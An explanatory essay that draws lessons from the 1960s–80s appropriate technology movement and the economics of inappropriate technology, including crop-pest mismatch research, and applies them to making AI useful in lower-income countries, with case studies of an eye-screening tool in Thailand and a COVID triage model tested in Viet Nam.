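# Lessons from the appropriate technology movement for steering AI toward lower-income countries

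## What was the appropriate technology movement, and why does it matter for AI?

Appropriate technology is technology chosen or designed to suit the incomes, skills, materials and institutions of the place where people use it. From the mid-1960s, a loose movement of economists, engineers, charities and aid officials promoted it as an alternative to shipping rich countries' machinery to poor ones. They worked on cooking stoves, wind pumps, brickworks, small hydroelectric plants and hand tools, and founded institutes to spread them. A few of these technologies came into wide use, but users abandoned many others for reasons that are partly known.

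Artificial intelligence raises a version of the same problem. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, while governments and aid agencies look for ways to make the technology useful in lower-income countries (the World Bank's low-income and lower-middle-income groups). Some of the problems that arose with pumps and stoves may recur with software, while others may have no counterpart.

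### From the spinning wheel to the aid agencies

Mohandas Gandhi anticipated the movement in India when he urged his compatriots to reject foreign factories in favour of cottage industry and the spinning wheel. The American journalist Wade Greene, in *An Introduction to AT* (1978), saw this as India's home-grown version of appropriate technology. E. F. Schumacher (1911–77), the German-born economist who gave the movement its theory, admired Gandhi but, as Varma explains in *E. F. Schumacher* (2003), thought India's traditional tools too unproductive to improve conditions in the villages.

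Schumacher worked for twenty years for the National Coal Board, Britain's state-owned coal company. Leonard (2022), in *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’*, describes him helping to close pits and mechanise the coalface while he pressed for simple tools abroad. A United Nations mission to Burma in 1955 had turned him against Western development plans. In November 1962 he went to India for six weeks to advise the Planning Commission, which drew up the country's five-year plans. He toured workshops and factories and wrote a report urging cheaper technology. According to Varma, the planners welcomed the advice but did not carry it out.

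Western economists were more critical of him. His former colleague Nicholas Kaldor led the attack at a 1964 conference on development in Cambridge, and Leonard reports that many of the Indian and African delegates wanted the most advanced technology they could get. Their objection persisted. In 1978 Greene encountered the charge that rich countries were handing out second-rate technology and keeping the best for themselves. Kaplinsky (2009), in *Schumacher Meets Schumpeter*, describes scientific and professional elites in poor countries who saw the whole movement as an attempt to keep their countries underdeveloped.

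Schumacher, George McRobie (his assistant at the Coal Board) and Julia Porter of the African Development Trust brought together about twenty volunteers to form the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG). "Intermediate technology" was Schumacher's earlier term for tools more productive than traditional ones but much cheaper than modern industrial ones. Kaplinsky dates the founding to 1964. Practical Action, as the group has called itself since 2005, dates the founding to 1965 and the first operations to 1966.

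Schumacher believed that most of the necessary knowledge already existed but that the people who had it did not know of one another, so the group began by sharing information. Its catalogue, *Tools for Progress* (1967), offered rice hullers, a hand-powered loom for mats, an animal-drawn bar that served as plough, harrow or hoe, and greenhouse smoke-bombs containing DDT or similar pesticides. It listed a British supplier for each illustrated item. The group's first overseas project, in 1972, was egg-packaging equipment in Zambia. Existing machines made far more egg cartons than most rural areas could use, and Greene recalls the group's small-volume carton machine as one of Schumacher's favourite examples.

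Then Schumacher's *Small is Beautiful* (1973) became a best-seller, and governments took an interest. In the United States, Congress's technology office set up a task force, the federal government opened a National Center for Appropriate Technology, California had a state office, and the US Agency for International Development funded a non-profit called Appropriate Technology International. President Carter received Schumacher in 1977. In the Netherlands, Eindhoven University of Technology had an appropriate technology group by 1976. *Information Paper on the Appropriate Technology Group* (Attwood and van Bronckhorst, 1976) presented the group to a United Nations meeting in Vienna. West Germany's aid agency, GTZ, created the German Appropriate Technology Exchange (GATE) in July 1978. Practical Action counts more than 1,000 such organisations worldwide by 1984.

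That number overstates the movement's influence. Greene, writing at the height of the American boom, asked around and found that nine people in ten had never heard the term. A directory of activities compiled with National Science Foundation money had some 200 American entries and only 70 from elsewhere. Some of that imbalance is to be expected in an American survey, but much of the activity Greene describes did concern American energy and farming. Kaplinsky judges that Schumacher's call reached mostly charities and some national aid agencies, and that the spread of the tools remained largely an "act of charity" on the fringe of the institutions that allocated money. After the 1970s, many low-income governments were busy with structural adjustment, the market reforms that international lenders demanded, and often looked to East Asia's industrial exporters as their model.

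The movement then seems to have shrunk and been absorbed rather than crashed. GATE answered about 17,000 letters in its first eight years. When GTZ reorganised in 1988, GATE stopped running its own projects and became a coordinator. *GTZ adopts GATE principles* (Technical Centre for Agricultural and Rural Cooperation, 1990) presented this change as a success for GATE's ideas. GATE was still listed in INASP's directory of organisations, *Appropriate Technology*, in June 2004. ITDG lasted better, with 300 staff and nearly 100 projects in 2000, though by then it also rebuilt housing after earthquakes, ran food security programmes and campaigned on energy policy. In Design Observer's *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, the social entrepreneur Paul Polak declared the movement dead and blamed tools that their intended customers couldn't afford.

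### Schumacher's argument

Schumacher measured technology by equipment cost per workplace, the capital needed to give one person a job. Using symbolic figures, he called the indigenous technology of a typical poor country a £1 technology and that of the rich countries a £1,000 technology. He proposed aiming for a £100 technology, which would cost a hundred times as much per workplace as the traditional kind and a tenth as much as the modern kind. He was therefore asking for a large step up from village hand tools, rather than simply defending them.

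Why not go straight to £1,000? Schumacher gave two reasons. Modern factories in the cities undersold rural producers and destroyed traditional jobs faster than they created new ones. The unemployed then moved to cities that could not employ them either. His other reason was arithmetical. The time a worker needs to save for a workplace is

years of saving = (cost of workplace ÷ annual income) ÷ share of income saved.

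In rich countries, he observed, a workplace cost about one year's income, so a worker who saved a month's pay each year could own it after twelve years. Where a workplace costs ten years' income, saving at that rate would take 120 years. The symbolic prices fit this pattern if a rich worker earns £1,000 a year and a poor one £100. The poor worker could then never save enough for the £1,000 workplace, but could buy the £100 workplace after twelve years, just as in a rich country. Technology at the higher price could arrive as a gift or a state project, but local savings could not pay for it to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

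The arithmetic holds income fixed, although people buy better machines to earn more, and it leaves out credit. A worker who can borrow needs a machine that earns more than the repayments, whether it costs one year's pay or ten.

At Cambridge, Kaldor objected that intermediate technology would waste capital and produce goods that could not compete. Kaplinsky explains the economics behind this objection, drawing on Richard Eckaus and other economists. Engineers in high-wage countries had done nearly all the work of improving production methods, so the improved methods used a lot of capital. The neglected, labour-intensive methods might need more capital as well as more labour for each unit of output. For example, £1,000 might buy either one modern workplace that makes 1,000 units a year or ten intermediate ones that make 80 units each. The intermediate workplaces would employ ten people instead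 of one, but would make only 800 units a year from the same scarce capital.

Schumacher had conceded that output might at first be lower in exceptional cases, but he argued that people who have work, however unproductive, begin to care about making it more productive, and that total output would catch up. Whether it would depends on how much output is lost per pound of capital and how fast the newly employed improve. Both differ between bricks, cloth and electricity, so neither side could settle the question in general terms.

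### A device or a way of choosing?

In *Small is Beautiful* Schumacher asked for workplaces that were located where people already lived, cheap enough to create in large numbers, and able to operate with little skill, using mainly local materials to produce goods mainly for local use. He also wanted equipment simple enough to repair on the spot. Many of his followers treated these requirements as a specification. Kaplinsky still defines appropriate technologies by their properties: labour-intensive, simple to run and repair, small in scale, made for low-income consumers and easy on the environment. The list that Greene found among American enthusiasts in 1978 also included small scale and environmental harmlessness, but it replaced the poor-country version's emphasis on jobs with renewable resources, community control and creative work. Varma notes the same split. A rooftop solar panel, for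 example, could meet the American criteria without providing the jobs that the poor-country version called for.

The fullest critique of such lists came from inside the movement. In *Technology Choice*, Willoughby (1990), who had spent two years as a volunteer in community development in Western Australia, argued that defining appropriate technology by fixed characteristics makes sense only for a specified setting. He preferred to define it by a general principle, as technology tailored to a particular place and time, including its politics and property relations. Borrowing the idea of a niche from ecology, he argued that a machine has a good or poor "technological fit" with its surroundings, much as a species does well or badly in a given habitat. On this view, the movement's main product was a method for choosing and developing technology, and the devices were results of that method.

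Willoughby's best example is the biogas digester, a tank in which dung ferments into cooking gas. A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore found that where a few landowners dominated the village, smaller digesters widened the gap between those landowners and poor peasants. Larger digesters owned and run by groups of peasants would have helped the poor most. Willoughby would therefore call the small digester the wrong choice for that village, although someone judging it against a list of properties would call it appropriate and, so long as it made gas, a success.

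His definition could make the movement's claims impossible to disprove. If a technology counts as appropriate only when it fits, a defender can say after every failure that the technology was never appropriate. Willoughby admitted that he was stipulating a meaning, not describing how people used the term. But he also required that someone had actually gone through the process of tailoring the technology, which allows a test of whether projects that studied their users and institutions beforehand did better than projects that did not. He was less confident that anybody had the means and the motive to do such work at scale. In a later chapter, *A Review of Plausible Criticisms*, he accepted that political obstacles left the strategy's prospects beyond the margins in doubt.

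He also said that the people who choose a technology seldom get prompt or adequate feedback about it, which matters for any attempt to track its results. By the time the harm is visible, the money has been spent and the equipment may be too inflexible to change.

### What nobody counted

No organisation appears to have kept a register of appropriate technology projects from beginning to end. The surviving records are mostly of activity: 7,000 copies of *Tools for Progress* sold, 17,000 letters answered in Germany, a thousand organisations. None of these figures shows how many machines were still running after five years. Practical Action's chronology of its first half-century lists many new offices, prizes and royal visits but no failed projects. This is normal for an anniversary document, but it means the chronology cannot be used to work out a success rate.

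Well-documented cases are unusual. Researchers and journalists wrote about devices that sold in huge numbers and about expensive failures such as the African tool carrier, a frame for interchangeable farm implements. Polak notes in Design Observer that investigators have fully documented the tool carrier's failure. A village workshop that closed quietly in its third year left few records. The famous cases can therefore show how a technology succeeded or failed, but not how likely success was.

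"Success" can mean adoption, survival or benefit. Adoption means that people take up the technology, and it is stronger evidence when they pay for it than when they accept it as a gift. Survival means that the technology still works and people still use it years later. Benefit means that users are better off than they would have been without it, and measuring this requires a comparison with people who did not get it. The small digesters in Reddy's villages could have succeeded on adoption and survival and still left the poor relatively worse off. Abandonment does not always mean failure, since a family that gives up an improved lamp because the electricity grid has arrived has lost nothing.

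### The terms and aims on the AI side

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time, so newer models replace older ones in this category every few months. Most people use these models over a network, with a phone or laptop sending a question to the provider's data centre and receiving the answer. The user needs a connection, pays whatever the provider charges, and depends on the provider to keep the service running.

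The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it without asking permission, and modify it. One common modification is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to fit a language, task or place. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, but somebody still has to supply the training examples.

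"Small AI" is the World Bank's name for tools that address a narrow local problem and can work with scarce power, connectivity and devices, whatever the size of the underlying model. The Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) includes examples such as apps that identify crop pests from a photograph taken on a basic smartphone and handheld devices that screen for tuberculosis without constant broadband. The Bank reports that 2.2 billion people remain offline and that low-income countries account for less than one per cent of ChatGPT use, although they hold several times that share of the world's population. Its success stories deserve the same caution as those of the appropriate technology movement, because the Bank promotes small AI and chose the stories itself, and they don't show how many similar pilots failed.

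People who want AI to serve poorer countries may have any of three goals. The first is to shape its capabilities, so that it can, for instance, understand spoken Hausa or recognise a cassava disease. The second is to widen access, so that more people can use the AI that already exists. The third is to share the benefits, so that countries that do not own the leading companies get some of the income and decision-making power. Achieving one goal does not ensure the others. An app might diagnose cassava disease perfectly but reach only farmers with good phones and send its subscription fees abroad. Schumacher hoped to achieve all three at once, because a worker who owned a £100 workplace would have a suitable tool, be able to use it and keep the earnings.

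Whether the experience of Schumacher's movement applies to AI needs to be tested, and there are good reasons for doubt. A second pump costs about as much as the first, while a second copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. A farmer who consults a model over a network doesn't have to buy a workplace, so the 120 years of saving apply only to a country that wants to own the data centre. Schumacher's first aim was to create jobs, whereas many buyers of AI hope to need fewer workers. A pump needs a mechanic in each village, while a provider can correct a faulty model for every user overnight, but the provider can also withdraw the model from all of them at once. A lesson from the movement carries over only where its cause is also present in AI. If pumps stood idle because no one nearby stocked the spare part, that lesson applies to a crop-advice service only if the service depends on something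 similar, such as a data connection that somebody must pay for every month after the pilot grant has run out.

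## Why does technology invented in rich countries often fit poorer ones badly?

Kaldor doubted that labour-intensive methods could compete, and with the machines on sale in 1964 he may often have been right. But that doesn't explain why nobody had built better machines for those methods. Economists who study the problem usually answer with the inappropriate technology hypothesis, which holds that inventions suit the conditions of the rich countries that make them and so yield less elsewhere. The hypothesis is true only if countries differ in which machines serve them best and inventors neglect the machines that would serve poor countries best.

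### The cheaper machine depends on the country

Economists use the term "choice of technique" for deciding how to combine machines and workers when more than one combination will do the job. Suppose two machines can each make a million identical bricks a year. The automatic one costs $100,000 and needs one operator, while the hand-fed one costs $20,000 and needs ten. Suppose also that a worker in a rich country earns $30,000 a year, and that interest and wear there cost 10 per cent of a machine's price each year. In a poor country, a worker earns $1,000 a year, but loans are more expensive, so interest and wear cost 25 per cent.

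| | Automatic machine | Hand-fed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost in the rich country | $10,000 + $30,000 = $40,000 | $2,000 + $300,000 = $302,000 |
| Yearly cost in the poor country | $25,000 + $1,000 = $26,000 | $5,000 + $10,000 = $15,000 |

Each total is rK + wL, where K is the price of the machine, r the yearly charge on it, L the number of workers and w the wage. The hand-fed machine is cheaper whenever

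w ÷ r < (extra price of the automatic machine) ÷ (workers it replaces) = $80,000 ÷ 9, or about $8,900.

The left-hand side measures how expensive labour is relative to capital. It is $300,000 in the rich country and $4,000 in the poor one, so the two brickworks should buy different machines. The automatic machine would be the cheaper choice in the poor country only if wages there rose above about $2,200 a year.

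This result depends on who pays for the equipment. A brickworks that gets its equipment free from a donor compares only the wage bills, $1,000 for the automatic machine and $10,000 for the hand-fed one. It therefore chooses the automatic machine, even though that costs the donor and the brickworks more in total. The result also depends on the hand-fed machine using less capital per brick, which Kaldor doubted. If the hand-fed machine cost $110,000, it would be the more expensive choice at any wage.

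### Why the better-suited machine may not exist

The standard theory of growth assumed that technical progress raised the productivity of every technique at once. In that theory, output per worker is y = A·f(k), where k is capital per worker and A is a single productivity level shared by all techniques. In 1969 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued that engineers and workers learn mostly about the machines they use. On their view, the relation is closer to y = A(k)·f(k), where each technique has its own A, which grows only if someone is producing with that technique or a very similar one.

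In the brickworks example, suppose that decades of engineering in rich countries halve both the machinery and the labour that the automatic technique needs for a million bricks, while nobody improves the hand-fed machine. In the poor country, the automatic technique now costs $13,000 a year and the hand-fed one still costs $15,000, so the brickworks switches and nineteen jobs in twenty disappear. The switch saves the country $2,000 a year, but the same improvement in the hand-fed machine would have cut its cost to $7,500, saving $7,500 a year. To an outsider, however, it looks as if modern machinery was better all along.

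Frances Stewart, a development economist who wrote on the subject through the 1970s, added that firms in an industry typically have only a few techniques to choose from. As Verhoogen (2022) summarises her work in *Should “Appropriate Technology” Be Revived?*, each technique uses capital and labour in nearly fixed proportions, and choosing a technique often means choosing a product too. Better products usually need newer and more capital-intensive equipment, so the minimum capital a firm needs per worker rises with the quality of what it makes. A hand press may make soap that is good enough for a village market, but not the uniform wrapped bars that a supermarket chain orders. A firm that wants the chain's business has to buy the capital-intensive machine, however little its workers earn.

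Verhoogen lists several findings that fit this account. In Mexico, wage gaps widened within plants that began exporting more, as one would expect if better products require more skilled workers. In Tanzania and Ethiopia, recent growth in manufacturing output brought few new jobs in firms with more than ten employees. Other causes could produce the same patterns, and Verhoogen says only that mismatch seems likely to play a part. Hardly anyone has tracked which machines such firms chose and which they turned down.

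Susanto Basu and David Weil made localised learning into a theory of growth in 1998. In their model a country learns from another's experience only if the two use similar amounts of capital per worker. Productivity in the poor country improves when

|k_rich − k_poor| < γ,

where γ is the distance over which a lesson still applies. A country with $5,000 of equipment per worker gains nothing from improvements to techniques that need $200,000, even if the blueprints are free and nobody obstructs their use. Acemoglu (2022), in *The New (More) Inappropriate Technology*, goes further and thinks that technologies relying heavily on capital may even do harm in countries that have little of it. The model is more hopeful than that sounds, because a country that saves enough comes within range of techniques that others have already improved, and can then grow very fast. Poor fit is a stage that a country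 can leave, although leaving it takes the savings that Schumacher thought poor workers could not make.

Skill may matter as much as capital. Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), in *Productivity Differences*, start from the observation that poor countries use many technologies that rich countries designed around their own well-educated workforces. Write N_H for the stock of technology that skilled workers use and N_L for the stock that unskilled workers use. In the model inventors serve the rich countries' market, so that

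N_H ÷ N_L is proportional to H ÷ L in the rich countries,

where H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers. The more graduates rich countries have, the more of the world's invention goes into tools for graduates.

A hypothetical example shows how this hurts even a country with open access to every technology. Suppose research has raised a skilled worker's output to 10 units a day and left an unskilled worker's at 3. Average output is 6.5 units in a country where half the workforce is skilled, and 3.7 in a country where only a tenth is. If researchers had divided their effort differently, so that skilled workers produced 6 units and unskilled workers 5, the averages would be 5.5 and 5.1. This would have closed most of the gap between the countries but left the rich country worse off, so its inventors had no reason to work that way.

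The theory also predicts that productivity gaps between rich and poor countries will be widest in medium-technology industries. Unskilled workers do the simplest tasks everywhere and skilled workers do the hardest, so countries use similar tools for both. For the tasks in between, rich countries use skilled workers with much-improved tools, while poor countries use unskilled workers with neglected ones. Acemoglu and Zilibotti report cross-industry evidence for this pattern, though a country's medium-technology industries may also lag for other reasons, such as unreliable power or poor transport.

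### What inventors get paid to work on

Acemoglu and Zilibotti's argument relies on directed technical change, the theory that inventors aim at the problems and markets that pay most. In its simplest form, a company pays for research when

chance of success × number of users × share who pay × profit per paying user > fixed cost of research.

Breeding a new seed is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand farmers plant it or a million. More users spread that cost, so one might expect a problem that afflicts tens of millions of people to attract research however poor they are.

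Suppose that research on either of two crop pests would cost $50 million and have an even chance of producing a resistant seed. The first pest lives in a rich country, where a million farmers would each gain $400 from the seed, or $400 million in all. They can afford a price that leaves the company $200 profit per farmer, and patent law ensures that nine in ten of them pay. Expected revenue, net of the cost of producing the seed, is 0.5 × 1,000,000 × 0.9 × $200 = $90 million. This exceeds the $50 million research cost, so the company goes ahead.

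The other pest lives in a poor region, where 20 million farmers would each gain $40. The total benefit is $800 million, twice as much. But these farmers have little cash before the harvest, so the company can make only $5 on each sale, and seven in ten of them would replant saved seed or buy copies. Expected revenue is 0.5 × 20,000,000 × 0.3 × $5 = $15 million, which is $35 million short. Public research and purchase commitments are meant to fill this sort of gap. The company could turn the project down even if it knew exactly how many poor farmers there are and what they lose.

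Weak patent protection explains much of the mismatch in this example, as it does in Acemoglu and Zilibotti's theory. Stronger protection would raise the share of farmers who pay and so draw research towards poor countries' problems, but farmers who now copy seed for nothing would have to buy it. Even if all 20 million paid, the company would expect $50 million, barely enough to cover the research.

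Research may also cost less when it addresses local problems. A breeder in Iowa has local seed stocks, test fields full of Iowa's pests, and colleagues who have studied the same insects for decades. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Inappropriate Technology*, base their theory on this advantage rather than on patent law, and consider it the better match for their data. If revenue were the only obstacle, a bigger prize would solve the problem wherever the researchers worked, but their location matters if knowledge is local. The United States accounts for a quarter of the world's research investment, and Africa and South Asia together for 3.6 per cent, according to Harvard University's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*.

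### Measuring the mismatch with crop pests

Until recently the hypothesis rested on theory and case studies, because researchers could judge how well a technology suited a place only by how productive it was there, which is what the hypothesis is meant to explain. Moscona and Sastry avoided this circularity by studying crop pests and diseases. A pest is either present in a country or absent, it attacks only certain crops, and a computer can search patents for its scientific name. Pests also destroy between 50 and 80 per cent of the world's potential harvest, by the estimates that Moscona and Sastry cite.

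Maize is a clear example. Genetic engineers have given some maize varieties a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant produce a toxin. The toxin kills insects by binding to receptors in their gut. Those receptors differ between species, so each toxin works on only a few of them, and seed designed against one pest may do little against another. Moscona (2023), in *(In)appropriate Technology in Agriculture*, counted 5,007 biotechnology patents related to the European maize borer and 327 related to the maize rootworm, both serious pests in the United States. He found only five for the maize stalk borer, which eats about a tenth of Kenya's maize every year.

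Moscona and Sastry compiled a list of 4,951 pests and diseases from an international database and searched the world's biological and chemical farm patents for each name. Pests found in the United States averaged 57 patents each, and the rest averaged 11. Inventors also patented about seventeen times as much against a pest present in their own country as against one that was absent. For pests that live in only one country, the average was 42 patents if the country was the United States, 1.9 if it was India and 1.0 if it was Brazil. India and Brazil are huge farm producers, so a shortage of affected farmland can hardly explain the difference. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, since a public institute may release a useful seed without patenting it, but closing a gap this large would take a great deal of unpatented work.

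To measure how badly one country's technology should suit another, Moscona and Sastry compared the two countries' pests crop by crop:

mismatch = 1 − (pests in common) ÷ √(pests in country 1 × pests in country 2).

The result is 0 if the two countries share all their pests and 1 if they share none. If one country had 90 maize pests, another had 40, and they shared 30, the mismatch for maize would be 1 − 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The same two countries could have a much smaller mismatch for wheat. Kenya and India, for example, differ from the United States about equally in their wheat pests, but Kenya differs considerably more in its sugarcane pests.

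This variation between crops makes the study persuasive. Kenya differs from the United States in income, roads, courts, schools and much else, but those differences are the same whether a Kenyan farmer is growing wheat or sugarcane. Moscona and Sastry could hold all of these differences fixed by comparing crops within a country or a pair of countries.

They first tested whether mismatch keeps seeds from spreading between countries. Breeders who want legal protection for a plant variety must register it separately in each country, under the same name everywhere, so the registers show where a variety went. For example, a cotton called Sicot 53 appeared in Australia's register in 1999 and in Brazil's in 2003. Across 62 countries and 109 crops, a typical level of mismatch reduced such transfers by 30 per cent. Almost all of the effect came from mismatch with the three countries that bred the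 most varieties of a given crop. Mismatch with countries that bred few varieties had no detectable effect, as the hypothesis predicts, because those countries have little to pass on.

Many African countries do not protect plant varieties and so keep no such registers. Moscona and Sastry therefore used household surveys in eight countries, including Burkina Faso and Uganda. Smallholders were less likely to plant improved seed where a crop's pests differed more from those in the leading breeding countries. The survey answers are noisy because farmers often do not know what they have planted. When other researchers tested crop DNA, they found that farmers had correctly reported what they had planted about 60 per cent of the time in Ethiopia and 70 per cent in Tanzania.

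Harvests followed the same pattern as seeds. A one-standard-deviation rise in a country's pest mismatch with the leading breeding countries was associated with a fall of 0.43 standard deviations in its output of the crop. Places with unfamiliar pests might also have unsuitable soil or weather, but the result held after controlling for the yield that agronomists would predict from local geography. It also held among the states of India and of Brazil. When Moscona and Sastry replaced the leading breeding countries with each of the world's other countries, the estimated effects centred on zero.

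The Green Revolution also makes it hard to argue that the pest measure only identifies naturally bad land. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments and foundations paid for crop breeding in the tropics, and the centres of research moved. Output then grew faster in places whose pests resembled those around the new breeding centres, even though soil and climate had not changed.

Moscona and Sastry used a model to estimate how much this mismatch contributes to world inequality in agricultural productivity. They assumed that researchers knew as much about neglected pests as about those of the leading countries, let farmers switch crops and seeds accordingly, and recalculated productivity everywhere. In the 2022 version, average productivity more than doubled and the spread between countries shrank by 15 per cent. Their *Inappropriate Technology* (2025) attributes 15 to 20 per cent of the differences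 in agricultural productivity across countries to mismatch. They describe the scenario as deliberately extreme, and no plausible research budget would bring it about, so it measures the size of the problem rather than the return on any particular programme.

### Slow adoption and weak institutions

Other economists mainly blame barriers to adoption. They think useful knowledge works in most places and crosses borders easily, but poor countries lag because insecure property rights, scarce credit, bad schools and protected monopolies stop people from taking it up. In *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), these barriers leave a country further behind the frontier, and therefore poorer, but it still grows as fast as the leaders in the long run.

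In a textbook model of catch-up, a country closes a fraction μ of its gap with the frontier every year while the frontier advances at a rate g. The country's productivity settles at μ ÷ (μ + g) of the frontier's. If the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year, a country that closes 6 per cent of the gap annually ends up at three quarters of the frontier's level, and one that closes 2 per cent ends up at half. Both then grow at 2 per cent a year. In this model, better institutions raise μ, so poor countries can narrow the gap without anyone inventing new technology for them.

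Economists cannot use national statistics alone to decide between this account and the inappropriate technology hypothesis. When they compare countries' incomes, they usually add up the contributions of capital and education and attribute the rest to total factor productivity, the A in the earlier formulas. Gancia and Zilibotti (2009) point out that this method equates technology with an unexplained residual and cannot identify what the residual consists of. A would be low whether a country refused good seed or nobody had bred good seed for it.

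The pest study partly separates the effect of mismatch from the effects of bad courts and scarce credit. Those problems affect all of a country's crops, so they cannot easily explain why the crops with unfamiliar pests do worst. Moscona and Sastry also did not find that mismatch obstructed seed transfers more or less in low-income countries, or in countries where few children attend secondary school. Mismatch therefore looks like a cause in its own right, and some apparently slow adoption may be farmers' sensible response to it. Moscona and Sastry cite Tavneet Suri's finding that Kenyan farmers vary in their use of hybrid maize because some gain more from it than others.

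Moscona and Sastry look only at differences between crops within a country. This makes their comparison convincing, but it also removes everything that raises or lowers all of a country's crops together, including most of what people mean by weak institutions. Their regressions therefore cannot measure how much those things matter. They also cannot directly measure how much poorer a country is because of mismatch, since a farmer who gives up maize for cassava reduces the maize harvest without necessarily producing less food. The 15 to 20 per cent estimate comes from the model, and it depends on how readily the model's farmers switch crops and how prices respond.

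Even if the estimate is right, at least four fifths of the differences have other causes. These include soil, irrigation, fertiliser, machinery and schooling as well as slow adoption and bad institutions, so the last two may matter more than mismatch, but the estimate does not prove it. The African surveys also suggest that mismatch explains only part of the problem. Moscona and Sastry calculate that without mismatch, improved seed would be 14 per cent more common among smallholders, from a base of 17.9 per cent. If that is a proportional increase, about four farmers in five would still plant traditional seed.

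An imported technology can suit a country badly and still be the best one available until somebody develops a better one, so keeping it out will not necessarily help. Verhoogen describes a Brazilian programme that taxed licences for foreign technology and used the money to subsidise research at home. The firms most exposed to the programme took out more patents and spent a larger share of their wages on less-educated workers, which is roughly what Schumacher's followers would have hoped for. But they also ended up employing about 16 per cent fewer people than comparable firms.

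It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond farming. Pests are an unusually clean case because a country can acquire capital and skills through saving and schooling, but neither changes whether its crops face the stalk borer or the rootworm. Scientific tools also change how specific an invention has to be. Moscona notes that gene editing might make it cheaper to breed crops for neglected regions, or might encourage companies to tailor seeds even more closely to their best customers. Acemoglu expects large-scale data collection to encourage this closer tailoring and warned in 2022 that AI could become the "mother of all inappropriate technologies", but he offered no measure for AI comparable to a list of pests.

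## Is AI built for rich countries a poor fit elsewhere?

Nobody has yet measured mismatch in AI as Moscona and Sastry did for crops. The evidence on AI consists mostly of case studies, many of them from clinics, and tests that compare how well a model performs in English and in other languages. This evidence goes out of date quickly. The best-known failures involve models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may not repeat all of them.

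### Four kinds of mismatch

AI built for rich countries can be a poor fit elsewhere in its language, its knowledge of local facts, the professional norms it follows and the physical conditions it assumes. A maize farmer in northern Nigeria might ask a phone app, in Hausa, why her plants have holes in their leaves. The app might misunderstand her Hausa, or understand it but blame an American pest instead of the stalk borer. It might identify the stalk borer but advise her to send a sample to a laboratory, as an American farm adviser would, when there is none within reach. Or it might give excellent advice, but only after she uploads a sharp photograph over a connection that keeps dropping.

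Language mismatch begins in training, because a language model learns from text, mostly from the internet, where English dominates. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that English accounts for 43 per cent of the web addresses in a large public archive of pages and 61 per cent of the training datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The number of people who speak a language matters less than the amount of text they have put online. Hausa has 94 million speakers in Nigeria, but far less digital text than Swedish or Finnish. Text in dialects is scarcer still, because people speak them more than they write them. In one study the Bank cites, a leading model's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to about 65 per cent when researchers replaced one key word in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent.

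Gaps in a model's knowledge also begin in training, and testing can miss them. A model cannot learn about a crop disease, a by-law or the usual blood values of a group of patients if its training data leaves them out. If its developers then test it on data from the same places, the test won't reveal the gap. The World Bank compares using such a model elsewhere to shipping a tractor built for a thousand-acre farm to a farmer with less than one acre. A poorly suited model is harder to spot than an oversized tractor, because its wrong answers can read as well as right ones.

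AI systems learn professional norms from what doctors, teachers and engineers in rich countries have written about good practice. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023), in *Technology for Development*, warn that Western systems may recommend digital whiteboards and slide presentations to schools that cannot afford them. This advice is factually correct and would be reasonable in the schools its sources describe. Physical conditions, by contrast, cause problems only when people use the system and the light, camera, power supply or connection is worse than the developers assumed.

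### An eye-screening tool in Thailand

The standard example of physical mismatch comes from Thailand, an upper-middle-income country. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that were using a Google system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Thailand had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses normally sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist and could wait ten weeks for a result. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, in MIT Technology Review, reported that the system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

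Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and, for safety, set it to reject any picture below a set quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The connection was also slow. Each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse complained of screening only ten patients in two hours.

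The system's poor fit with Thai clinics may not have been due to the country's income level. The Hospitalist describes a study at Temple University's health system in the United States, where staff in primary care clinics also struggled to take usable pictures. The system may have suited eye specialists' offices better than general clinics in any country.

Work on the tool continued after that failure. Researchers later tested it at nine Thai primary care sites in the study *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, and it performed about as well as retinal specialists. It still rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Google now reports more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. The model could already read adequate photographs in 2020, but obtaining them remains difficult.

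### A British triage model in Viet Nam

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) tested a much narrower kind of AI, a model that uses a patient's vital signs and blood tests to estimate whether they have COVID-19. They trained it on Oxford hospital records from before the pandemic and during its first wave, then tested it on later patients there, at three other British hospital groups, and at two hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi.

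The researchers measured how often the model rates a randomly chosen infected patient as more likely to be infected than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored between about 0.76 and 0.82 at the British sites, but only 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, it correctly cleared only about one in seven uninfected patients at the two Vietnamese hospitals.

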